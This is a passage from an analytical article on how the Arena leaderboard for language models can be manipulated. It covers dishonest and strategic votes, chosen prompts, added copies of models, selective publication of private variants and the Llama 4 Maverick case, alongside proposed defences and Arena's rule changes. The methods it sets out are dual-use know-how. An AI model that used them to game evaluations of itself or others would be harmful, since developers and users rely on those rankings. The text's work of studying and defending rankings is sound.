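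The ranking as a whole was much more stable than first place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues compared the order before and after their changes using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Thirty well-chosen reversals lowered it to about 0.985, meaning that about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models had changed order. Removing a whole model changed the ranking far more. Without the most influential model and the 6% of votes that involved it, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places.

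Steering is harder because a manipulator can't edit old votes and has to work with whatever battles come up. In this test, the researchers tried to move a chosen model across a boundary one place away, such as from sixth place into the top five. They could vote either way, declare a tie or skip the battle. Their method needed about 74 votes on average across the data sets, while Min and colleagues' strategy of rigging every battle needed about 92. The data sets were small and each move was a single place, so these results don't show how many votes a campaign on the live site would need.

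A few added votes barely changed the confidence intervals, because an interval's width depends mostly on how many votes a model has in total. Adding 25 well-chosen battles reduced the overall uncertainty in the Arena scores by about 1%, and adding 12 battles chosen to narrow one model's interval narrowed it by less than 1% on every data set.

### Calling a tie a tie

If two models are less than a point apart, the leaderboard could report them as tied. LMArena made a similar defense in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, complaining that its critics had left out the confidence intervals when they reported differences between scores.

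Arena used to give each model the best rank that its interval allowed, so several models could share first place. It calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the recorded votes and refitting the scores to each sample. In July 2025, it switched to another method. That November, it adopted a format that gives every model a unique rank based on its score and shows ties only in the range of possible ranks beside it. This seems worse for anyone who reads only the first column.

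Shared ranks are only somewhat less fragile. When Huang, Shen and colleagues tested the older system, deleting 29 of the 57,477 Arena votes changed the group of models in first place. Changing that group took 125 deletions on Vision Arena, up from 28 without shared ranks, but only 25 on Search Arena, down from 61. The number can fall because the group changes whenever a model joins or leaves it, even if the leader stays the same.

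Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the lower model's whole interval had to rise above the other's. This took 13 times as many changes on average. On the Arena data, where they tested the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place, the number of deletions needed rose from 2 to 19.

Reporting ties still seems right to me, but only because its errors are milder. Adding one model too many to a tied group misleads readers less than naming the wrong winner.

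### Worst cases and ordinary error

The two-vote result depends on removing the most influential votes, so a couple of stray clicks wouldn't normally change the leader. When Huang, Shen and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Arena votes, or about 575, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. When they deleted 0.1%, it stayed first in 97. On every other data set they tested, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials with 1% of votes deleted at random.

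Collecting more votes doesn't eliminate the worst case either. Suppose two models meet a million times and one wins 50.5% of the battles. The margin of error is about a tenth of a percentage point, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the lead. But deleting 10,000 of the winner's 505,000 votes, or 1% of all votes cast, would leave the models tied. With ten million votes and the same win rate, the margin of error would be smaller, but deleting 1% of the votes, all from the winner, would still produce a tie.

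In their slides for the study, Huang, Shen and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data changes it. By that standard, a 50.4% win rate is questionable no matter how many people vote. That seems too harsh if the question is which model these voters preferred, because the answer is clear.

The rule makes more sense for someone who wants to know which model will do better on her own work. According to ICML's abstract for a keynote talk on the study, the tasks behind a ranking are rarely a perfect random sample of future tasks. Confidence intervals don't account for that mismatch. A lead that depends on 1% of the votes could disappear for a company whose staff never ask the kinds of questions that produced those votes.

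## Tilting a ranking by choice of prompts and added models

A person who knows which questions suit a model can raise its rank by asking more of them, even if she always votes for the answer she prefers. Adding other models to the list can have a similar effect, because votes on the new models change every model's average. Checks for fraudulent votes don't help in either case, because the votes are honest.

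Fleisig and colleagues call these methods strategic prompting and strategic nomination. They measured both on a public set of just over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models, collected in the summer of 2024.

### Two ways to move an average

A Bradley-Terry fit, like the Borda count, ranks models by their average win rate, so a different mix of prompts or opponents can change the order.

Suppose a model wins 50% of its battles in general but 70% of those with Hungarian prompts, which are very rare. If someone sends enough Hungarian prompts to make up a tenth of the model's battles, its average win rate rises to 52%. Against opponents of equal strength, that raises its rating by about 14 points. The model also gains on any rival that does worse in Hungarian.

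Adding copies of one model can change which of two others ranks higher. Suppose a list ranks 55 models by average win rate, so that each has 54 opponents. Model A averages 50% and its rival B averages 52%. Model C loses to A 60% of the time but beats B 55% of the time, so each new copy of C adds a 60% result to A's average and a 45% result to B's. After eight copies, A ranks higher, with 51.3% to B's 51.1%. Adding copies of C would help A relative to B even if C usually lost to B, as long as A did better against C than B did.

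Strategic nomination could not work if the Bradley-Terry formula described the votes perfectly. Under the formula, the model with the higher score has a better chance against every opponent, so no added model could favour the lower one. Real votes depart from the formula because models are good at different things, and because luck affects any win rate based on a limited number of votes.

### Gains on the Arena data

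To test strategic prompting, Fleisig and colleagues found the language in which each target model ranked highest. They then added up to 10,000 battles in that language, or about 10% of the data, by copying existing battles and their votes. Hungarian prompts raised Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th, Croatian prompts raised Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd, and Scots prompts raised Phi-3 Medium from 46th to 32nd. As few as 500 added prompts moved some models in the ranking.

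A site might notice a sudden flood of prompts in Scots. A campaign that chose prompts by whether they involved creativity, complexity, specialist knowledge or maths would be harder to spot, and when the researchers grouped prompts this way, the largest gain was still 14 places. Such a campaign's effects could also outlast the votes, because researchers reuse Arena prompts to test later models.

To test strategic nomination, they looked for the model whose copies would help each target most, then added as many as ten copies. Each copy came with all of the original model's battles and votes. One target rose from 19th place to 4th, but most gains were between one and seven places. Finding the best language and the best model to copy for all 55 targets took less than five minutes on one processor.

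The researchers also tested dishonest votes on the same data:

| Method | Most added | Largest gain | Models to recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen prompts | 10,000 battles | 15 places | None |
| Copies of another model | 10 copies | 15 places | None |
| Copies, then chosen prompts | 10 copies and 10,000 battles | 45 places | None |
| Dishonest votes, each one calculated | 10,000 votes | 20 places | Both in each battle |
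| Dishonest votes, simple rule | 10,000 votes | 15 places | The target only |

The simple rule is to vote for the target if it appears, and otherwise for the worse answer. It worked better than the calculated votes near the top of the list, putting 15 models into the top five compared with eight.

A model that gains 45 places in a list of 55 rises from the bottom ten to the top ten. Such a gain was exceptional, since only nine models rose more than ten places in the combined test.

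### How much of the gain is luck

Copying old battles also repeats any chance results in them. Fleisig and colleagues considered every language with at least 20 battles. Twenty battles involve at most 40 different models, so in the rarest languages a typical target appears once or not at all. If it happens to win its only battle, 10,000 battles copied from those 20 will include about 500 copies of that win. In a real campaign, the model would have to answer new prompts, and it might lose most of those battles.

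The researchers' own regression fits this explanation. Having few battles in the target's best language was the strongest predictor of a large gain from prompting. A fairer test would choose the language using half of the votes and take the added battles from the other half. Gains from broad categories such as maths are probably more reliable, because those categories should contain many more votes.

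Luck affects the added models too. With 100,000 votes spread over 1,485 possible pairs, each pair has about 67 votes on average. A win rate based on that many votes has a typical chance error of about 6 percentage points. Searching the whole list for the most helpful model therefore tends to pick out lucky results, which adding ten copies then multiplies. In the combined test, the added prompts came from data that already contained the copied models, so one lucky result could be copied twice. This may help explain why the combined gain was larger than the sum of the two separate gains.

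Fleisig and colleagues found that including a single family of models already on the list, such as Claude, could move another model up or down by as many as four places. Removing the same number of battles at random accounted for some of these moves but not all. In a smaller set of Arena votes, Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that removing one heavily tested model led to five changes in the membership of the top ten.

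*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) looked for departures from the formula in 1.8 million Arena votes, enough that luck matters less. It found that votes between related models are more one-sided than the scores predict. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its untied battles against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against other models implied 60.3%. Correcting for this pattern moved no model by more than three places, partly because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models.

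That result suggests similarity between models in the same family alone gives a manipulator little to exploit on a large leaderboard. However, Bakshi and colleagues did not test adding copies of a model, and a manipulator would look for the most unusual matchup on the list, not a typical one.

### Easy targets and larger leaderboards

For both strategic nomination and dishonest votes, the best predictor of a large gain in rank was the number of models scoring within 50 points above the target model. A small rise in score can move a model past several others at once.

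Fleisig and colleagues varied the size of their dataset from a quarter to twice the original. Manipulating the same share of votes produced roughly the same gain each time, so the number of manipulated votes needed for a given gain grows roughly in proportion to the total. The evidence is weaker for the larger sizes, because the researchers created them by resampling the same 100,000 votes.

Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes. At the same proportions, 500 prompts in the experiment correspond to 25,000 on that leaderboard, and 10,000 correspond to 500,000. Ten copies on a list of 55 models correspond to about 55 copies on the live list of roughly 300, which the site would very likely notice. Smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, have about as many votes as the experiment did and seem more vulnerable. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues did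 not try to change any model's rank on the live site.

### Copies of one's own model

A developer can also enter several copies of its own model in the hope that one ranks higher by chance. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this tactic. The paper assumes that every copy appears on the public list, unlike the private variants that some developers test before a release. It also assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula is exactly right, so the copies' scores differ only by chance.

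They call the benefit of an extra copy the "lottery ticket" effect. Suppose the chance error in a score has a standard deviation of 10 points. A single entry will average its true score, but the better of two copies will average about 6 points above it, and the best of six about 13 points above it. Each copy is also a new opponent for every model on the list, which can help or hurt the original.

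Hays and colleagues proved that, with enough models and enough votes per pair, the lottery ticket effect is the larger of the two effects for any model that has a real chance of winning but isn't certain to win. Winning can mean coming first on a narrower list that matters to the developer, such as a list of models anyone can download. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

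They then ran simulations that treated Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true ones. One extra copy raised some models by seven places or more. The gains were largest in the coding, expert and multi-turn categories, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, and much smaller on the main text leaderboard. Models at the very top and bottom gained almost nothing, so extra copies are more useful for climbing through the crowded middle of the ranking than for reaching first place.

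More votes would reduce these gains by reducing the role of chance, but they would not remove a gain from strategic nomination if the added model really suits the target.

### Limits on entries

The simplest defence, which Fleisig and colleagues suggest, is to stop anyone from submitting many similar models at once. But a site may not have access to a model's parameters, and Hays and colleagues point out that a developer could change a copy slightly to avoid detection. A site could compare the models' answers instead. However, Bakshi and colleagues found that different versions of one model were 2.4 to 3 standard deviations more similar in wording than the average pair of models, so a check based on wording would flag many legitimate new versions along with the copies.

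Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank, which doesn't require the site to recognise copies. Each developer ranks its own models in advance. The site then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it.

Suppose a developer enters two copies and ranks copy 1 above copy 2. If copy 1 gets 1,090 points and copy 2 gets 1,110, both end up with 1,090. If copy 1 gets 1,110 and copy 2 gets 1,090, both keep their scores, and the developer's best score is 1,110. In both cases, the developer's best score is the one copy 1 received, so entering copy 2 brought no advantage.

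In the simulations, this rule nearly eliminated the average gain from copies. It also made the overall ranking more accurate, even when developers made moderate mistakes in ranking their own models.

The rule depends on developers committing to a ranking of their models before they see any scores. Hays and colleagues warn that a developer could enter copies one at a time, placing each new copy above the earlier ones, until one scored well. A developer might also rank a weaker downloadable model above a stronger private one to protect its position on the list of downloadable models.

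You-Rank-We-Rank wouldn't do much against strategic nomination either. Copies of another model can raise the target's fitted score before the site corrects it, and a target that its developer ranks first keeps that score.

### Grouping prompts

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested how repeated prompts affect a ranking. They compared 17 models on 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro also ranked first. They then added copies of prompts on which it had done badly. After 250 copies, it had fallen well down the ordinary Elo ranking.

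Their alternative treats evaluation as a game with three players. One player chooses a model, another chooses a challenger to beat it, and the third chooses a prompt that separates the two. The ratings come from an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. A copied prompt gives the third player no new option, so how often a prompt appears shouldn't matter.

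But a game can have many equilibria, and common ways of choosing one give extra weight to options with many copies. Liu and colleagues therefore designed a selection rule that counts identical options as one. With this rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed first even after they added 500 prompts. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes a related method and proves that copies don't affect it.

These methods would be hard to use on a site like Arena. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues needed judgements on all 136 pairs of the 17 models, while an Arena visitor normally judges one pair. An AI judge could supply the rest, but the ranking would then no longer be based on users' votes alone. In this experiment the judge also rated its own answers, which Liu and colleagues warn it may have favoured.

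Fleisig and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy, sorting prompts into groups and giving every group equal weight, but they did not test it. Equal weights would protect the ranking from a flood of prompts in a common language, but make rare languages much easier to exploit. With 40 languages, each one would determine 2.5% of the ranking, including a language with only 20 of the 100,000 battles. Somebody who added 20 more battles in that language would supply half of its votes and so control 1.25% of the ranking. Under the ordinary count, that much influence would take about 1,250 battles.

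Grouping prompts by topic also leaves some groups with too few votes. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) sorted Arena prompts into 30 groups by similarity. For one experiment, it selected five models that each had at least five comparisons in every group, but five comparisons give very little information about how good a model is.

A site could instead fix each group's weight at its past share of the votes. Extra Hungarian prompts would then make the Hungarian results more precise without giving them more weight. This seems better than equal weights, but a manipulator could still choose a kind of prompt that doesn't have its own group. Fleisig and colleagues also outline, only as theory, a version of the Bradley-Terry fit in which similar prompts and answers share a score, so each repetition has less effect than the last.

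Whether a site should correct for common prompts at all is also debatable. According to *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), about 30% of the prompts in an Arena data set concern programming and software development, and some groups of prompts are highly repetitive. If many people want help with code, a ranking of general usefulness should arguably reflect that. Liu and colleagues accept that ignoring repeated votes goes against the spirit of voting theory.

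Their argument for doing so is partly about incentives. In a simulation, they repeatedly added whichever new model would get the highest Elo rating, and the models came to specialise in the skills that appeared most often in the prompts. Adding the prompts that best separated the models made them specialise even more. The simulation did not include real developers, who also have customers to satisfy, so it can't show how strong the incentive to specialise is in practice.

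### Harmonic weighting

Another defence is a harmonic version of the Borda count, which Nauru uses for elections. It gives a voter's first choice one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. Kiribati uses the Borda count itself for some elections, and Fleisig and colleagues cite research that documents strategic nomination there. The same tactics seem much less effective in Nauru. Under the harmonic rule, a rival pushed from 40th to 50th place on a ballot loses only a two-hundredth of a point.

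Arena's voters don't rank every model, so Fleisig and colleagues had to adapt the rule. They first ranked the models by how many others each one beat head to head. They then gave every win by the model at rank r a weight of

w = (1 − β) + β/r

and fitted the Bradley-Terry scores to the weighted wins. Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary fit, and setting it to 1 gives the full harmonic weighting. They tried five values against strategic nomination:

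| β | Largest gain | Average of each model's best gain | Kendall's tau with the ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 1 |
| 0.25 | 14 places | 2.74 places | 0.993 |
| 0.50 | 10 places | 2.63 places | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average gain. It also reverses the order of about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models even without manipulation. 0.5 seems better to me because it gives the lowest average gain, limits the largest gain to 10 places and reverses only about 19 pairs.

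Smaller gains may remain because the first step also counts copies as opponents. If the target beats the copied model and a rival loses to it, ten copies raise the target's count of beaten opponents by ten and leave the rival's unchanged.

The weighting also distorts the scores. With β at 0.75, each win by the top model counts as 1 and each win by the second counts as 0.625. If the two models split 100 battles evenly, the weighted totals are 50 and 31.25, as if the top model had won 62% of the time. That puts them about 80 points apart even though voters like them equally. Readers could no longer use the scores to predict how often one model beats another.

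## Private testing and selective publication of scores

Private testing lets a developer hide low scores that would stay visible if every version of a model were entered publicly. The developer puts several unreleased versions on Arena under code names, compares their scores and releases the version that did best. The published score will tend to be too high, even if every voter is honest and the site calculates every score correctly.

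### Why the best of several scores is too high

Each additional private variant gives another chance of a high score by luck, just as each additional public copy does. If each score has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 10 points, one variant has a 16% chance of scoring at least 10 points above its true level. With ten equally good variants, the chance that at least one will do so is 82%.

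For N equally good variants, the formula is

expected best score = true score + σ × m(N)

where σ is the standard error and m(N) is the average value of the highest of N random draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Private variants | m(N) | Points gained by luck when σ is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8 |
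| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. In Arena's worked example from mid-2025, 37 points separated the second-placed model from the tenth, so 20 points would correspond to about four places in that range.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates the standard error from the number of votes. If a model's opponents are about as strong as it is, then

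σ ≈ 347 / √n

where n is the number of votes on the model. With 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place on the leaderboard, σ is about 11 points. With 3,000 votes it is about 6, which would cut the luck in a test of 27 variants from 22 points to 13. The paper replaces m(N) with √(2 ln N), an approximation that is too high for tests of this size. For 27 variants and a standard error of 10 points, it gives 26 points instead of 20.

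### Luck and better choices

Votes cast after a model's release gradually remove the bonus from luck, because the developer chose the variant before anyone cast them. The speed depends on whether the site keeps the earlier test votes. If it discards them, the bonus disappears as soon as new votes replace them. If it pools old and new votes, a 20-point bonus from 1,200 test votes shrinks to 10 points after 1,200 new votes and to 2 points after 10,800 new votes in total.

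Real variants also differ in quality. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, in addition to the standard error of 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, and the best of 27 will average 28 points above a typical variant. Half of that lead is luck, and the other 14 points will remain when new votes are collected because voters do prefer the chosen variant.

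*The Leaderboard Illusion* treats score gains as inflation whether they come from luck or from selecting a better variant. In one of its simulations, a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one because the weaker family's developer could choose among several variants, while the stronger family had a single entry. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note objecting to the study, Arena accepts only the luck as a bias and argues that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job!"

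Arena seems right that the second half is not an error in the score, since someone who uses the chosen variant gets the model voters liked. But private testing is unfair if only some developers know about it, and the variant Arena's voters like best may not be best for other people.

### Counting the private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* combined records of about 2 million battles with leaderboard data on 243 models from 42 developers. Eight of its 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs. Cohere makes language models that compete on Arena, so these authors had a commercial interest in the findings. The paper discloses this and explains that the project began when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than competitors' models.

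Arena leaves private variants out of the data it releases, so the researchers wrote a program that visited the site about 150 times a day between January and March 2025. The program asked both models in a battle who they were, which prevents a vote from counting. It then asked an easy question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie.

The researchers used 5,864 battles to attribute 64 private models to ten developers. Meta had 27, Google 10 and Amazon 7. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for questions about images. The researchers found no private models from academic labs. The responses of another 14 private models never identified their developers.

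Models sometimes misreport their origins, so these attributions are not certain. A model code-named "kronus" identified itself as Meta's in 73 battles, but "unicorn-engine-4" did so only once. LMArena did not dispute the count in its published response. Llama 4, the model family Meta was about to release, came in more than one size, so the 27 variants may not all have been candidates for the same leaderboard entry. If they weren't, the 20-point figure, which was calculated for 27 equal variants, overstates how much luck raised any one published score.

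The researchers also suspected that private testing began earlier, though the evidence is only circumstantial. Google's Gemini took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another version of Gemini regained the lead the next day. A developer would find it hard to build two leading models in a week, but one already testing several variants could release them in quick succession.

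### How many points private testing adds

In the study's simulation, the variants had an average true score of 1,200, and the best of 20 scored about 50 points higher. LMArena objected that the first version just drew random numbers with an arbitrary spread. The revised version simulates battles and fits Bradley-Terry scores to them, but the result still depends on how much the researchers assume the variants differ. By the formula above, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. The paper is also inconsistent, because a summary of the same simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from only 10 variants.

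Arena ran its own simulation with identical models and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The formula in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 18 points for the same case, or 14 with the more exact value of m(50), so the two sides nearly agree on the effect of luck. *Feedback on Figure 7* says the study exaggerated the effect tenfold, but it compares Arena's figure for luck alone with a figure that also includes the gain from choosing better models.

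In March 2025, the researchers also tested private variants on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

LMArena replied that the scores are not evidence of a difference in quality because their confidence intervals overlap. That is correct, but the models were identical, and the experiment shows that a developer could have published 1,069 instead of 1,052 by luck alone. Given the width of the intervals, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time.

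Two different variants of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. If the variants were equally good, a 38-point gap would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so at least some of the difference was probably real. But two variants are too few to show how much variants usually differ, and most of the disagreement about the size of the gain from selective publication depends on that. Arena could settle it by publishing the spread of scores among each developer's private variants, without naming the models.

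### Who knew about private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes private testing as an "unstated policy" that only a few preferred developers knew about. LMArena replied that the policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for.

The published rules partly support each account. LMSYS (2024) explained that developers could test an unreleased model anonymously, and that Arena would share the result with them privately and then remove the model. The rules did not mention testing several variants at once. In its response, LMArena promised to state explicitly that every developer could do so, which suggests that the rules had not made this clear.

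LMArena pointed out that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Cohere had never tested a private variant before the study, and only learned that others were testing several after it contacted LMArena in November 2024. LMArena gave Cohere access when it asked, but that doesn't mean other developers knew they could ask.

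Arena also defended the practice itself, arguing in a statement on X quoted by The Decoder that if early testing helps models suit "millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

### Unequal numbers of battles

The study also found that Arena showed some models far more often than others. The highest share of a day's battles that included any one of a developer's models was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI and 18% for Meta, compared with about 3% for Reka, a small startup, and for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab.

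Some of these figures come from small samples. OpenAI's 34% is based on just 100 battles that the program recorded on one day, so its margin of error is about 9 percentage points. Taking the highest of many daily figures also exaggerates the result, just as picking the best of many private scores does, especially for developers with more models. But neither problem could produce a gap as large as 34% to 3% if the true rates were equal.

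LMArena did not deny the differences and said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. However, *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites a December 2024 policy in which LMArena committed to showing all models at a consistent rate. Google's 34% was also for an unreleased model, code-named "enigma", which had no public rank.

Extra battles don't by themselves raise a model's score, because Arena's calculation corrects for how often each pair of models meets. They make the score more precise, which reduces the role of luck in a private test. But they also give the developer more prompts to learn from, and models that rarely appear have less certain ranks.

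LMArena said the study put open models' share of battles at 8.8%, and that the true share was 40.9%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and a separate 29.7% for open-weight models, which people can download but whose licences restrict their use. These add up to 38.6%, so the two sides mostly disagree about which models count as open.

### Removing models

Arena regularly stops using older models in battles. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Arena had silently removed 205 of 243 models, while the site's public code listed only 47 as retired. The researchers counted a model as removed if it averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025.

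The 205 models can't all have been removed silently. Adding the 47 that LMArena listed as retired gives 252, but there were only 243 models in total, so at least nine must be in both groups. LMArena therefore removed between 158 and 196 models without listing them. That is still most of the leaderboard. LMArena did not dispute this, and it promised to mark retired models clearly.

About 80% of proprietary models had been removed, compared with 88% of open-weight and 89% of open-source models. Some removals are unavoidable, since Arena can't test a model that its developer has withdrawn.

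Removing a model can also distort the scores of those that remain. The Bradley-Terry fit assumes that a model's old results still describe it, but the prompts change over time. In the study's data, the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model good at Russian but removed from the site in 2023 would keep a score based mostly on English prompts.

One simulation tested how removing a model affects a leaderboard when the mix of tasks changes. It used four models and two kinds of task, with most of the first 1,000 battles on one kind and most of the next 1,000 on the other. Removing one model halfway through changed the final order of the four. But the simulation used extreme win rates, with one model beating another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second, so it can't show how much removals have changed the real leaderboard.

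A second simulation, with seven models, showed that scores also become unreliable when too few pairs of models have been compared directly. If no battles connect two groups of models, the formula has no basis for comparing models across them. The researchers showed that heavy removals made this more likely, but did not show that it had happened on Arena.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, and a version of its Maverick model named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental took second place on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users who tried the official release soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen in Arena battles.

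Arena said in a statement that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced the statement on his blog on 8 April (Willison (2025) collects posts about the site). Arena also publicly released more than 2,000 of the battles and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. Press reports that month put it in 32nd place.

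Most of the 30-place fall must have come from differences between the models, because luck would have had too small an effect. Choosing the highest scorer among 27 equally good variants, with a standard error of 10 points, would raise the score by about 20 points, while the top ten models alone spanned 63 points in Arena's mid-2025 example. Arena's voters did prefer the experimental version, and more votes would have confirmed its high rank. The score was misleading because readers took it for the score of a model they could download.

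Both organisations contributed to the confusion. Meta had labelled the model as experimental, but submitted a version that differed from its main release. LMArena put it on a leaderboard that was only for publicly released models under its 2024 rules. A few weeks later, LMArena wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with this case.

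The Maverick case is closely connected to Meta's testing of 27 private variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes, in the abstract of its conference version, one developer testing 27 private variants before it made one public, which ranked second. Nobody has published the scores of the other 26, so outsiders can't tell how much Meta gained by choosing among the variants and how much by training a model specially for Arena's voters.

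### How the rules have changed

In its response to the study, LMArena promised to mark a score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The mark would stay until the released model had received another 2,000 votes. In a mid-2025 version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena stated for the first time that developers could test multiple variants. It also promised a public list of retired models from 15 June and the release of all votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July.

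The rules that LMArena (2025) published in September went further by labeling a score "preliminary" if any of its votes dated from before the model's release, however many variants the developer had tested. But LMArena also replaced the figure of 2,000 with "enough fresh votes", promised to share only portions of the site's data, and made it official policy to show high-scoring models more often. By April 2026, Arena had changed that policy to show all public models at the same rate, with some exceptions.

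The April rules also address the problem that Maverick exposed. A developer can now get a score on the leaderboard up to two weeks before a model's full release, but it must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or keep Arena from publishing the score.

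These conditions should discourage a repeat of the Maverick case, though a developer could still enjoy two weeks of publicity before anyone noticed a difference. They don't stop a developer from choosing among private variants. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, have adopted only some of the changes that *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended:

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's current rule |
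|---|---|
| Publish the score of every private variant permanently | Arena shares the results privately with the developer |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers can test several, within the system's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena can retire models for several reasons, with no fixed shares |
| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty fastest | All public models usually appear at the same rate, with adjustments |
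| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

The "preliminary" label is a reasonable way to deal with luck if enough new votes come in. The rules don't specify whether the old votes still count afterwards. If they do, a model with 2,000 test votes and 2,000 new ones would still have half of its lucky gain when the label was removed. Ranking models only on votes cast after their release would avoid this but delay their ranking.

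Publishing every variant's score would also reveal how much of a developer's success came from choosing the best-scoring variant, but it would discourage private tests, which let visitors try models early and help developers find faults before a release. Publishing only the number of variants tested for each model would be a smaller step. Readers could then estimate how much luck contributed to a model's score, and the developer's unreleased models would stay anonymous.

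Limiting a developer to three variants at a time would reduce the role of luck in a single round of tests. But unless the limit covered every variant tested before a release, the developer could test three, withdraw them and test three more.

### Selling evaluations to the developers on the list

Arena began as a university project with no customers, so it had little commercial reason to favour any developer. According to its 2024 policy, its only funding was gifts of money and computing credits with "no strings attached", though these gifts could have come from developers on the leaderboard.

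LMArena has since become a large business. It raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). Cooley, the law firm that advised the company, confirmed the second sum and the $1.7 billion valuation in *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026). On 8 October 2026 Arena announced that it had raised a further $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

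According to the same report, Arena launched a paid service called AI Evaluations in September 2025. It gives AI developers and other companies a detailed analysis of how models perform, based on feedback, including votes, from visitors who use the site for free. Arena's annualised revenue, its current rate of sales projected over a year, rose from $30 million in January 2026 to $100 million in June.

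In its October announcement, Arena argued that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in actual use, and offered to do it. It introduced a leaderboard for behaviour such as acting without the user's permission or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Developers will presumably care about their position on this leaderboard as much as on the others, and some of them may be Arena's paying customers.

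Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. They need investors to trust them, which is a reason to be accurate, but the companies whose bonds they rate pay them. Arena also depends on its reputation, and there is no public evidence that it has given a paying customer a better rank.

Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders could notice a formula that favoured one developer. It is much harder for them to check Arena's decisions about which models get extra battles, which ones to retire, and how many private tests it has room for. Those decisions were central to the dispute in 2025, before Arena launched its paid service. Arena doesn't mention that service in its current testing rules, which also don't require it to disclose which developers on the leaderboard are paying customers.

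## Training models on arena votes

Besides a score, a developer with a model on Arena gets prompts from real people that it can use to train its next model. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, Arena sends it every prompt the model answers, and the developer can keep a copy. If another company hosts the model, the developer often has to rely on public data or ask Arena to share some of its data, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

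Those prompts arrive without the other model's answer or the user's vote, which only Arena can supply. In March 2024, LMSYS promised to publish 20% of its votes periodically, along with the prompts and answers. Developers could ask for early access to some of their own models' battles, though LMSYS might hide the opponent's name. LMArena promised to release every leaderboard vote from July 2025 but planned to publish only some of the text. In its April 2026 rules, Arena says it shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models "to help them improve their models".

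Even without votes, a developer can use prompts to learn what people ask for and collect more training examples on those subjects. It can also pair the prompts with good answers, written by people or by a stronger model, and train its own model to imitate them. If it has the two arena answers to each prompt and the vote between them, it can train a reward model.

### Unequal shares of the data

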